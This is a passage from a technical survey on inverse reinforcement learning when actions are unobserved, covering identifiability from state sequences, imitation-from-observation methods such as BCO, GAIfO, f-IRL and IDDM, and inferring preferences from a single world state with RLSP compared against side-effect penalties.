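If full demonstrations can't distinguish between two rewards, state sequences can't either. A state sequence is a demonstration with the actions removed, so if two rewards produce every demonstration with the same probability, they also produce every state sequence with the same probability. The same argument applies to any less detailed record of a demonstration, even one with errors, as long as the errors don't depend on the reward. An observer who has only states may infer a narrower set of rewards than one who has full demonstrations, but only by making a stronger assumption about the reward or the person.

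Crossing out the actions may also tie rewards that the demonstrations would have separated. Whether it does depends on the dynamics.

### Recovering the policy from the transitions

With unlimited data, the observer learns how often each state follows each other state. Economists face the same problem when they study people whose choices they can't see. Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, write the observed frequencies as a mixture:

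$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

If the observer knows the dynamics, only the action probabilities are unknown. The equations have a single solution when the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no action's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'.

If the distributions are dependent, some numbers $c_a$, not all zero, satisfy $\sum_a c_a P(s' \mid s,a) = 0$ for every next state. Adding these equations over the next states shows that the $c_a$ sum to zero. So if a policy uses every action, adding a small multiple of $c_a$ to each action probability gives another policy that uses every action and produces the same state sequences. Cao and colleagues proved that every policy that uses every action is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. So if the reward is unrestricted, state sequences from a Boltzmann-rational agent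 are as informative as demonstrations only if the distributions are independent in every state the agent reaches.

The original house passes this test. One button always leads to A and the other to B, so each move shows which button was pressed, and leaving out the actions loses no information.

The test can work even when the observer can't tell which button produced a particular move. Suppose each button works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to the other room. If the person presses "go to B" with probability $p$, they are in B at the next step with probability $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$. If they are in B after 59.8 per cent of steps, then $p$ is about 62.2 per cent. Unreliable buttons make this estimate less precise. If they worked only 51 per cent of the time, the observer would need about 2,700 times as many steps as someone who could see the presses for the same precision. At 50 per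 cent, the moves would give no information about $p$.

### A button whose cost stays hidden

Suppose each room also has a third button, a stiff one that leads to B and reduces the person's reward by 1 when pressed. At temperature 1, the person presses the ordinary "go to B" button 2.7 times as often as the stiff one, and the camera records a move to B in 69 per cent of steps.

Someone who saw the presses could work out the cost from the ratio of 2.7, since its logarithm is 1. The camera shows only the two buttons' combined frequency. If $D$ is the reward for each step in B and $k$ is the cost of the stiff button, the log-odds of moving to B are

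$$0.5D + \log(1 + e^{-k}) = 0.81.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The table lists some of its solutions and what each predicts if the ordinary "go to B" button breaks in both rooms.

| Cost of the stiff button | Reward per step in B | Predicted moves to B after the breakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 53% |
| 1 (the truth) | 1 | 38% |
| Too high for anyone to press it | 1.63 | 0% |

The missing actions hide the cost of the button, and they also blur how much the person likes B.

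### Visits without their order

A record can also omit the order of events. Suppose a meter in the house with two reliable buttons reports only that the person spent 80 per cent of their time in B. This fits someone who heads for B with probability 0.8 from either room. It also fits someone who moves from A to B with probability 0.4 and from B to A with probability 0.1. In the long run, the second person must leave A as often as they leave B, so they spend four times as long in B as in A, or 80 per cent of their time.

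They would be easy to tell apart on camera, because the first changes rooms at 32 per cent of steps and the second at 16 per cent. The first person's behaviour fits a reward of 2.77 for each step in B and no penalty for moving, while the second's fits a reward of 1.30 for each step in B and a penalty of 1.30 for each move. A helper who confused the two might offer to carry the first person between rooms, although only the second is penalised for moving.

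### If the reward depends only on the state

Assuming a state-only reward removes both problems in the house. Pressing the stiff button carries no penalty, so a Boltzmann-rational person presses the two buttons to B equally often, and the combined frequency gives $D$. Moving itself carries no penalty either, so the person goes to B with the same probability from each room, and that probability equals the share of time they spend in B.

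The general reason is that, in the maximum causal entropy problem, the policy for a reward maximises that reward plus causal entropy. Suppose the policies for two state-only rewards have the same expected discounted visits to every state. Both policies then earn the same under the first reward, so the first policy must have at least as much entropy as the second. Swapping the rewards shows that the entropies are equal. Both policies are therefore optimal for the first reward, and since the optimal policy is unique, they are the same. Discounted visit counts thus lose nothing compared with demonstrations, though either record may still leave a state-only reward undetermined, as in the house with two floors.

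If the assumption is false, the inferred reward can be wrong. For the person with the stiff button, the assumption gives a reward of 0.24 for B instead of 1, and the state sequence is consistent with that value. The button presses would reveal the error, because the person uses the two buttons unequally. For the person who dislikes moving, the error can be detected from the state sequence but not from the meter's 80 per cent. The state sequence shows that they go to B with different probabilities from the two rooms.

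Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, show how to fit a state-only reward by maximum likelihood without seeing any actions. This sounds impossible, since the likelihood is the probability of the actions. But for a Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature 1, the logarithm of an action's probability is the state's reward plus potential shaping, with the values as potentials. Along a path, the shaping leaves only the first value:

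$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward parameters, and $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the demonstrator's behaviour. The right-hand side contains no actions. In the original house, if a person starts in A and goes to B 62.2 per cent of the time, the discounted log-likelihood is $0.622D - 2\log(1 + e^{D/2})$, which is highest at the true value, $D = 1$.

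Zeng and colleagues state this slightly differently in a lemma. Adding the demonstrator's entropy, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, turns the first term into the demonstrator's soft value. Maximising the likelihood is then the same as minimising the gap between the demonstrator's soft value and the best soft value under the candidate reward. As with feature matching, the equality can fail in a finite record if outcomes are random.

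Their algorithm alternates one step of improving the policy with one step of adjusting the reward, so it never has to solve the forward problem completely. They tested it on simulated robots, with one recorded trajectory from each demonstrator and six repetitions. One version learned a reward for states, and the other for state-action pairs.

| Robot | State-only reward | State-action reward | Demonstrator |
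|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The state-action version did better on three robots and worse on two. For imitation on these tasks, seeing the actions made little consistent difference.

### Summaries of whole paths

Many real records are even coarser than visit counts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) allows any *summary function* that turns a complete path into an observation. In their example, Alice can take several routes to work, each with different scenery, and the observer knows only how long her commute took. If the main road takes 20 minutes and the routes by the park and the canal each take 30, a 30-minute commute suggests that she gave up ten minutes for better scenery,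 but it doesn't show whether she prefers the park or the canal.

The likelihood of a summary $x$ adds up every path that could have produced it:

$$P(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{paths } \xi} P(x \mid \xi)\, P(\xi \mid \theta).$$

The number of paths grows very quickly with their length, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski offer two approximations. The first computes the best policy for a candidate reward, simulates paths from it, and averages the probability of the observed summary over those paths. If none of the simulated paths could have produced the observation, the estimate is zero, so they suggest adding a small constant. The second summarises the simulated paths and counts how often these summaries fall within a chosen distance of the observed ones. It requires a way to generate summaries but no formula for their probability.

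On a small grid, the exact method and both approximations recovered the reward parameters with good accuracy. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also fitted a model from cognitive science using only the time users took to complete a task, and obtained a plausible posterior. They report the whole posterior because a summary can leave much about the reward undetermined. When two rewards produce the same summaries, their relative probabilities remain the same as in the prior, no matter how many summaries are observed.

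### Actions with unknown effects

So far the observer has known what each action does. Hu and Xin study the harder case in which they don't. Their person chooses between two actions, such as working and shirking, and the next state is an average that depends on the choice and the present state, plus noise that doesn't depend on the choice. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average next states after working and shirking. If the observed average at time $t$ is $\mu_t$, the probability of working is

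$$p_t = \frac{\mu_t - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}.$$

The calculation for the unreliable buttons has the same form, with 0.9 and 0.1 as the two averages.

When $m_1$ and $m_0$ are unknown, Hu and Xin compare two periods. People may work less near the end of a job, but the effect of working stays the same, so any change in where a given state leads must come from a change in choices. The changes in the average, spread and skewness of the next state provide enough equations to find $m_1$, $m_0$ and both probabilities. The equations don't show which action is which, so Hu and Xin assume that working leads to higher outcomes. They also show that comparing two periods isn't enough if the only state variable is discrete, like the room in the house. In that case, they use two discrete variables that respond to the action independently.

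In simulations with samples of 10,000 and a simple linear model, the method's estimates averaged 0.87 for the reward from the state and 0.33 for the cost of effort, against true values of 0.8 and 0.3. Hu and Xin then applied it to US governors between 1950 and 2000 who could not run again. The state variable was the logarithm of public spending per person, and the hidden choice was whether to make an effort. They estimate that governors were 31 per cent more likely to shirk at the end of the term than in the first year. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that effort has the same effect throughout the term. If state legislatures stop cooperating with departing governors, for example, the estimate of the governors' shirking will include the effect of the legislatures' behaviour.

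### Filling in the missing actions

Machine learning researchers have mostly wanted to copy behaviour from state sequences, a task they call *imitation from observation*. The most direct approach is to guess the actions and then use a method that needs them. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, do this with an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action from two consecutive states. Their method, BCO, works as follows:

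1. Let the learner act at random and record each state, the action taken and the next state.
2. Train the inverse dynamics model on this record.
3. Apply the model to each pair of consecutive states in the demonstration, and fill in the most likely action.
4. Train a policy by behavioural cloning on the demonstrated states and the inferred actions.
5. If more practice is allowed, run the new policy, retrain the model on what happens, and repeat from step 3.

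The first two steps don't involve the demonstration, so the learner can do them in advance and reuse the model for other tasks. For a robot arm reaching for a target, the model's input describes only the arm, not the target's position.

Torabi and colleagues tested BCO on balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill, reaching with an arm and making a four-legged ant run. Its random practice took from 1,000 steps for the pole to 500,000 for the ant. Averaged over twenty runs, BCO performed about as well as methods that were given the demonstrator's actions, except on the hill, where it did worse. GAIL and a version of feature matching needed at least 40 times as many interaction steps to reach the same performance.

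This approach fails in the house with the stiff button. A learner who presses buttons at random finds the ordinary and stiff buttons equally likely to explain a move to B. The person used the ordinary button for 73 per cent of those moves, but the learner may attribute all of them to the stiff one and incur its penalty every time. Guessing each action separately can cause errors even when the policy is recoverable. If buttons work 90 per cent of the time, the most likely explanation of every move to B is "go to B", so the learner infers a frequency of 59.8 per cent instead of 62.2.

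In both cases, the right guess depends on the demonstrator's habits as well as on the dynamics. Step 5 is meant to address this by using a policy closer to the demonstrator's for practice. But *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) points out that the early policies often take misleading actions, and that retraining only on these tends to make the model worse. It proposes keeping some of the original random practice in the training data.

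### Matching transitions

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) introduces GAIfO, a version of GAIL that avoids guessing the actions. Its discriminator receives a state and the next state instead of a state and an action. Once the discriminator can no longer distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's, the learner has the same effect on the world as the demonstrator, though perhaps through different actions. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want to reproduce the effect. That is reasonable for copying a task, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the penalty for pressing the stiff button.

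In ten trials on simulated robots, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which was also given the demonstrator's actions. GAIfO did much better than BCO at hopping, walking and swinging up a pendulum. Torabi and colleagues suggest that BCO's small errors compound in these tasks, because an early mistake leads to states the demonstration never covered. GAIfO runs its policy in the environment as it learns, so it can correct such mistakes.

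Matching transitions preserves the order of events from one step to the next, which matching single states does not. Torabi and colleagues warn that matching single states can therefore fail in cyclic tasks. For example, someone walking clockwise around a room visits the same places as someone walking anticlockwise, so the places alone don't show the direction.

### Matching visits

If the reward depends only on the state, matching visits can be enough, and it can also produce a reward. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, look for a reward whose soft-optimal policy visits states as often as the demonstrator does. They measure the mismatch between the demonstrator's state distribution $\rho_E$ and the learner's $\rho_\theta$ by a divergence, a number that is zero only if the two agree. Their main result is a formula for how the divergence changes with the reward's parameters:

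$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{\tau T}\,\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_t h\Big(\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)}\Big),\ \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big).$$

The covariance is over the learner's paths, $T$ is their length, and $h$ is a decreasing function that depends on the chosen divergence. Because $h$ decreases, a step downhill raises the reward along paths through states that the demonstrator visits more than the learner. The algorithm repeats three operations:

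1. Train a soft-optimal policy for the current reward and collect its paths.
2. Train a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's states from the learner's. If it gives a state a probability $D$ of coming from the demonstrator, the ratio in the formula is $D/(1-D)$.
3. Adjust the reward by the formula.

The demonstrator is optional. A designer can write down the desired distribution instead, such as a cluster around a goal.

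With one recorded trajectory, the best version of f-IRL reached 93 per cent of the demonstrator's score on the hopper, 90 per cent on the walker, 95 per cent on the half-cheetah and 82 per cent on the ant. Maximum entropy IRL did about as well on the first three but reached only 54 per cent on the ant. These figures are averages over three runs. Ni and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards, and these scored between 82 and 102 per cent of the demonstrator's level. The rewards, unlike GAIL's discriminator, were therefore usable on their own.

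Ni and colleagues say that f-IRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant. That claim can hold only where complete demonstrations would determine such a reward, so it fails in the house with two floors. Their transfer test, which repeats the one with the disabled ant, gave weaker results than the claim suggests. An ant trained on f-IRL's reward scored 141, compared with 146 for maximum entropy IRL, 130 for adversarial IRL and 316 for the true reward. In Zeng and colleagues' later run of the test, their own method scored 188 and f-IRL 156, against 320 for the true reward. Ants trained on the learned rewards moved forward on two legs, but they scored at most 59 per cent of what ants trained on the true reward did.

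### The gap between the two kinds of data

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, measure what a learner can miss by matching transitions alone. Let $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ be the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures, and let KL denote the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If both act in the same environment,

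$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(a \mid s,s')\big).$$

A learner who sees the actions can minimise the left-hand side, and GAIfO tries to minimise the first term on the right. The last term, which Yang and colleagues call *inverse dynamics disagreement*, measures how much the learner and the demonstrator differ in the actions they use to make the same transitions. The proof compares their joint distributions over states, actions and next states. The dynamics are the same for both, so they cancel from the ratio of probabilities, and what remains splits into the two terms on the right.

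Suppose a learner in the three-button house goes to B as often as the person but always uses the stiff button. The transitions match, so the first term is zero, but the disagreement is 0.91. The learner's penalty for using the stiff button is 0.69 per step, compared with only 0.19 for the person.

Yang and colleagues note that the disagreement is always zero if each transition has only one possible action. Linear independence is a weaker condition, but it still ensures zero disagreement for a learner that matches the transitions perfectly. With the unreliable buttons, a move to B has two possible causes, but only one policy produces the demonstrated transition frequencies, so a learner that matches them has zero disagreement.

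The demonstrator's side of the disagreement can't be observed, so Yang and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the disagreement. In practice, their method, IDDM, matches transitions while spreading the learner's behaviour over states and actions as widely as possible. In the house, the learner would then use the two buttons to B equally, and the disagreement would fall from 0.91 to 0.08. The method replaces an arbitrary choice between the buttons with a cautious one, but it doesn't discover which button the person prefers.

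To test the theorem, they varied the number of ways to move between squares on a grid. With one way, GAIL and GAIfO earned the same reward, and GAIL's lead grew with the number of ways. They then compared methods on simulated robots, running each method at least five times. The table gives average scores on the three most complex robots.

| Method | What it sees | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
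| GAIL | States and actions | 3,250 | 6,279 | 5,509 |
| IDDM | States | 3,301 | 5,699 | 2,800 |
| GAIfO | States | 1,021 | 3,955 | −1,415 |
| GAIfO, matching single states | States | 1,023 | 2,897 | −5,062 |
| BCO | States | 1,266 | 4,557 | 563 |
| Demonstrator | – | 3,646 | 5,989 | 5,747 |

These differences overstate how much information the actions contain. IDDM learns from the same states as GAIfO, yet it matches GAIL on the hopper, so missing information alone can't explain GAIfO's low score there. Torabi and colleagues also found GAIfO comparable to GAIL at hopping, in a different simulator. The actions may matter more for the ant, since even IDDM reached only about half of GAIL's score there. But Zeng and colleagues' state-only method came within about 6 per cent of its state-action version on an ant, so better methods may close much of that gap.

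### From simulated states to video

Much of the interest in these methods comes from the huge supply of online video, which shows what people do but not their muscle commands. Video also lacks some of the state. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so when GAIfO learned from images, Torabi and colleagues gave its policy four frames at a time and its discriminator three. GAIfO did much better than BCO and about as well as a learner that saw the same images and received the true reward, but worse than the demonstrator, which had learned from exact positions and speeds. On these tasks, most of the gap between GAIfO and the demonstrator seems to come from seeing images instead of states, and little from the missing actions.

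*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) reverses the order of BCO. The learner first learns from the demonstration which kinds of change tend to follow each state, treating each kind as an unnamed action. It then needs only a little practice to learn which of its own actions causes each change. Most of the learning can therefore be done from recordings, without a robot.

The person on film usually also has a different body from the learner, which makes imitation harder. *AMP* (2021) trains simulated characters on motion clips with a discriminator like GAIfO's. Some of a human actor's movements are physically impossible for the character, so it can't match the transitions exactly, but training with the discriminator was still effective for a wide range of movements.

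Robotics researchers still use the technique of guessing the actions. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) builds on BCO and trains the inverse dynamics model on the robot's own movements. The actions it fills in are therefore the commands that would take the robot from one demonstrated state to the next. A robot needs these commands to copy a movement, but they can mislead an observer who wants to infer the person's reward. If the clip shows someone carrying a heavy box upstairs, the inferred motor commands show how hard the robot would have to work, not how much effort the climb took for the person.

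## Inferring a reward from a single observed state

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the present state of a room already reflects what people want, because people arrange the places they live in to suit themselves. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the unbroken vase on the shortest path. A robot that follows only the instruction breaks the vase.

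People forget to state such preferences because the world usually satisfies them already. Robohub describes a robot waiter that gets a reward of 1 for each dish it serves. That reward does not penalize the robot for tracking oil across the furniture, knocking over the wine cabinet while rushing, or continuing to serve during a power cut.

The robot can infer what Alice wants from the effort that went into the room's current state. An intact vase is informative because Alice had to keep walking around it, and few reward functions would lead her to do that. Dust would settle on the vase under nearly any reward function, so the robot learns almost nothing from it. To tell these cases apart, the robot must know how the world works, and Shah and colleagues assume that it knows the dynamics. They also assume that the reward depends only on the state and is a weighted sum of known features.

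### How much an intact vase shows

Suppose Alice is either careful or indifferent, and the robot starts out thinking these equally likely. At each step within reach of the vase, an indifferent person breaks it with probability 0.1 and a careful one with probability 0.01. If the vase has survived $n$ such steps, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{intact}) = \frac{0.99^n}{0.99^n + 0.9^n}.$$

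| Steps within reach of the vase | Chance it survives an indifferent person | Chance it survives a careful person | Probability that Alice is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (out of reach) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 55% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 72% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 99% |

The robot sees the same vase in every row but assumes a different history. If it assumes that Alice spent ten steps within reach of the vase, it is 72 per cent sure that she is careful. If a full demonstration then shows that she had only two real chances to break it, the figure falls to 55 per cent. An observer with only a snapshot has to assume the number of chances, which a demonstration would supply.

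If the number of steps for which the vase was within reach is unknown, the robot can average over the possibilities. If it assigns equal probability to all ten steps and to none, the probability that Alice is careful is 59 per cent.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Shah and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). They model Alice with maximum causal entropy IRL, without discounting, and assume that she acted for $T$ steps before the robot arrived. Call the observed state $s_0$ and write $\tau$ for a possible past, meaning the states and actions of the $T$ steps before it. The probability of the observed state is the sum over all the pasts that end there:

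$$p(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau, s_0 \mid w),$$

where $w$ holds the reward weights. RLSP looks for the weights that make this probability as high as possible. Its slope follows from the rule that the gradient of any positive quantity $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$:

$$\nabla_w \log p(s_0 \mid w) = \frac{\sum_\tau \nabla_w\, p(\tau, s_0 \mid w)}{p(s_0 \mid w)} = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, w)\, \nabla_w \log p(\tau, s_0 \mid w).$$

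The last factor is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if $\tau$ were a recorded demonstration. RLSP therefore runs IRL on every possible past and averages the results, weighting each past by its probability given the observed state and the current reward.

In a deterministic world, the gradient for one past is its feature totals minus the totals that the model expects from the same starting state. In a random world, those totals also contain luck, which a robot with one snapshot can't average out, so Shah and colleagues derive the exact gradient:

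$$\nabla_w \log p(\tau, s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \Big( \phi(s_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[F_{t+1}(s')\big] - F_t(s_t) \Big).$$

Here $\phi(s_t)$ holds the features of the state at time $t$, and $F_t(s)$ is the expected total of the features from time $t$ to the end for someone who is in $s$ at that time. The expectation is over the next states that Alice's action could have led to, so the outcome she happened to get doesn't count as something she wanted. Each term compares the feature total expected given her choice with the total expected under the model before she chose.

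In the two-room house, suppose the person starts in A, presses two buttons and is in B when the observer looks in. The only feature is being in B, and its weight $D$ starts at zero. Two pasts are possible, A, A, B and A, B, B, and at $D = 0$ they are equally probable. Under the model, the expected number of steps in B is one. The first past contains one, so its gradient is 0, and the second contains two, so its gradient is 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so the weight goes up.

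At $D = 1$, the model makes A, B, B the more likely past, with a probability of 73 per cent. The gradients are now −0.46 and 0.54, and their probability-weighted average is 0.27. The average never reaches zero, because a stronger preference for B always makes a single observation in B more probable. Without a prior, the weight would therefore keep growing. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, and with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weight in this example settles at 0.40.

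With twenty presses instead of two, the answer would still be 0.40, because the person can leave either room at any time and so the final room depends only on the last press. A broken vase, however, stays broken, so an intact vase shows that no earlier step broke it. A single state can therefore provide evidence about a long history when the damage would have been permanent.

The number of pasts grows exponentially with $T$, but RLSP never lists them. It works as follows:

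1. Start with any weights.
2. In a backward pass, solve the soft Bellman equation for $T$ steps to get Alice's policy at each time and the expected feature totals $F_t$.
3. In a forward pass from the possible starting states, compute for each state the probability of being there at time $t$, and the sum of the gradients of all the paths leading there, each multiplied by its probability.
4. At the observed state, divide the sum by the probability. Add the gradient of the log prior, adjust the weights and return to step 2.

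Both passes go through every state, so the method suits only small environments. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extends it to larger ones with learned models. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the full posterior, much as Bayesian IRL does, but it was slower and noisier in early trials and they did not pursue it.

### Tests in small worlds

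The inferred reward is hard to test by itself. It comes from assuming that Alice steered the world towards $s_0$, so it usually ranks $s_0$ at or near the top, and a robot that starts there and maximises it will tend to do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot an instruction that left out part of what Alice wanted, and had it maximise

$$R_{\text{inferred}} + \lambda R_{\text{instructed}}.$$

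They tuned $\lambda$ for each method and compared RLSP with three alternatives. The first followed only the instruction. The second also penalized any change from the features of the starting state. The third used *relative reachability*, which penalizes making states harder to reach than they would have been had the robot done nothing. In these tests RLSP was given the state Alice had started from.

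| Environment | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
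| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with the vase, RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases. It also inferred a small positive reward for carpets, because Alice's likely routes crossed them. Both penalty methods protected the vase too, one because breaking it changes a feature and the other because breaking it can't be undone.

The second environment adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position. The train moves regardless of what Alice wants, so a preference about its position doesn't help explain the observed state.

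In the apple environment, the robot was given no instruction, and the only hint of a task was that the basket, empty at the start, now held two apples. RLSP inferred that Alice likes apples in the basket, and the robot continued harvesting. A penalty on change cannot produce this behaviour, because a robot can avoid any such penalty by doing nothing.

The battery environment has a train that stops unless someone puts in a new battery every ten steps. Alice started with two batteries, and when the robot arrived, one was left and the train was running. The robot's instruction mentions both the train and the purple door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. The penalty methods treat using up a battery as damage, so in the hard version they let the train stop. RLSP inferred from Alice's use of a battery that using another was acceptable.

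RLSP failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route but on the robot's (top row of the vase table). Alice would have had to take a long detour to break the vase, which was improbable whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preference. The robot inferred a penalty close to zero for breaking the vase and walked through it.

Each of these worlds is a small grid with hand-chosen features, built to show one property of the method. The table shows what a single state can reveal under favourable conditions, but not how often real rooms are that informative.

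### Comparison with penalties on side effects

Penalties for side effects are the main alternative to inferring what Alice cares about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into two choices: a *baseline* state to compare the present state with, and a measure of how far the two differ. Relative reachability measures the difference as

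$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \max\big(\rho(s', x) - \rho(s, x),\, 0\big),$$

where $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the baseline, $n$ is the number of states and $\rho(s,x)$ says how easily the robot can get from $s$ to $x$. If the two-room house contains a vase, it has four states, and breaking the vase puts two of them permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. With two vases, breaking one costs 0.5 and breaking both costs 0.75. A cruder measure, which asks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline, charges the same for one vase as for a hundred.

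The choice of baseline matters just as much. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a customer. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led the robot to take the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Comparing with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem but can cause another. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt then put it back to be smashed, since that is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The most reliable baseline in the tests was the state that would have resulted if the robot had skipped only its latest action. Even this baseline depends on inaction being harmless. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the robot isn't penalized for spilling it.

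None of these penalties uses evidence about Alice. They therefore protect things that nobody has had occasion to protect, such as the far-away vase, but they also discourage changes that people would welcome, which is why they fail with the batteries. Robohub gives the example of a robot that buys coffee instead of making it, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee machine. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the task reward can outweigh the penalty, as it should when a robot has to break eggs for an omelette. That works for changes the instruction requires, but in the hard battery environment Alice forgot to ask for the welcome change, so no task reward offsets the penalty.

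Krakovna and colleagues expect RLSP to interfere with changes the robot didn't cause, as penalties based on the starting state do. In the toy train example, RLSP let the train run, but the robot's model specified that the train moves by itself. If the model had allowed only Alice to move the train, RLSP would have treated the train's position as her choice, and the objection would apply. Krakovna and colleagues also object that RLSP relies on someone having chosen the right features. Shah and colleagues accept this limitation, which relative reachability doesn't have.

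*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on the penalty with one that adjusts during use, and gives guarantees on how often violations occur. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have considered the side effects of language-model agents mostly when evaluating the agents, and less often when training them.

### An unknown start and an unknown length of time

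A robot usually won't know the state Alice started from, so Shah and colleagues repeated their tests with a uniform prior over all possible starting states. In the room with the vase, the robot inferred a smaller penalty for breaking it, because in many of the newly possible histories Alice never went near it. The spurious preference for carpets disappeared, since it had come from the small number of routes possible from the known starting state. In the apple environment, the basket might already have held an apple or two, so Alice might have picked fewer, and the robot inferred a weaker preference for apples. The robot still behaved well in all these cases.

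The uniform prior made the inference succeed with the far-away vase, where it had failed before. If Alice might have started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase became evidence that she was careful. Shah and colleagues note that uncertainty can improve the result here by widening the range of pasts the robot considers. In the vase calculation, a robot that knew the vase was out of reach would be 50 per cent sure that Alice was careful, and one that thought it might have been in reach would be 59 per cent sure. This improvement is partly accidental, because the second robot is safer as a result of knowing less. If it learned where Alice had really started, it should go back to 50 per cent.

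The robot also has to guess $T$, the number of steps Alice took. If it guesses too low, it performs worse, because one or two steps could have served many different goals. Guessing too high does little harm when the robot is learning what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice was careful. But it does make the robot worse at learning which tasks Alice wants done. Someone who picked two apples in a few steps probably likes apples, but someone who picked two in a hundred steps could have picked many more, so they evidently weren't interested. If the robot assumes 100 steps in the battery environment, the observed state makes sense only if Alice waited until the 98th to put the battery in, which no simple preference explains.

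Shah and colleagues consider RLSP reasonably robust to errors in $T$, because at worst the robot did about as well as it would have by following the instruction alone. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call it highly sensitive to $T$. The first judgement may concern the robot's behaviour and the second the accuracy of the inference. In the vase table, the inference can be far off, since a wrong number of steps can put the probability of carefulness anywhere between 50 and 99 per cent. But a robot on a grid only needs a penalty large enough to make it step round the vase, and many wrong values of $T$ produce one.

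RLSP also treats the observed state as the end of Alice's activity. A robot that arrives while she is baking would find flour on the worktop and might conclude that she likes it there. Chandra and colleagues drop this assumption, along with the fixed $T$ and the known starting point. In their model, a person heads for a single unknown goal, and the observer may see them anywhere along the way. For each candidate goal, the method adds up paths of every length that pass through the observed state, tracing them backwards to possible starting points and forwards to the goal. The observation is equally likely to fall on any step of a path, so each path contributes its probability divided by its length. For example, if the only path to one goal through the observed state has four steps, the only such path to another goal has eight, and the two are otherwise equally probable, the first goal is twice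 as likely as the second.

In one test, a fire alarm interrupts a person who is spelling a word with lettered blocks, and the observer has to work out the word and which blocks the person has touched. The model's answers in this and two other settings correlated strongly with those of 200 human participants. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret a scene, but it is weaker evidence that either the people or the model inferred the goals correctly.

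### Ambiguities that a single state adds

If two rewards can't be distinguished using demonstrations, they can't be distinguished using a state sequence or a single state either. A single state also lacks several pieces of information that a demonstration would provide, including how long the agent had been acting before the state was observed.

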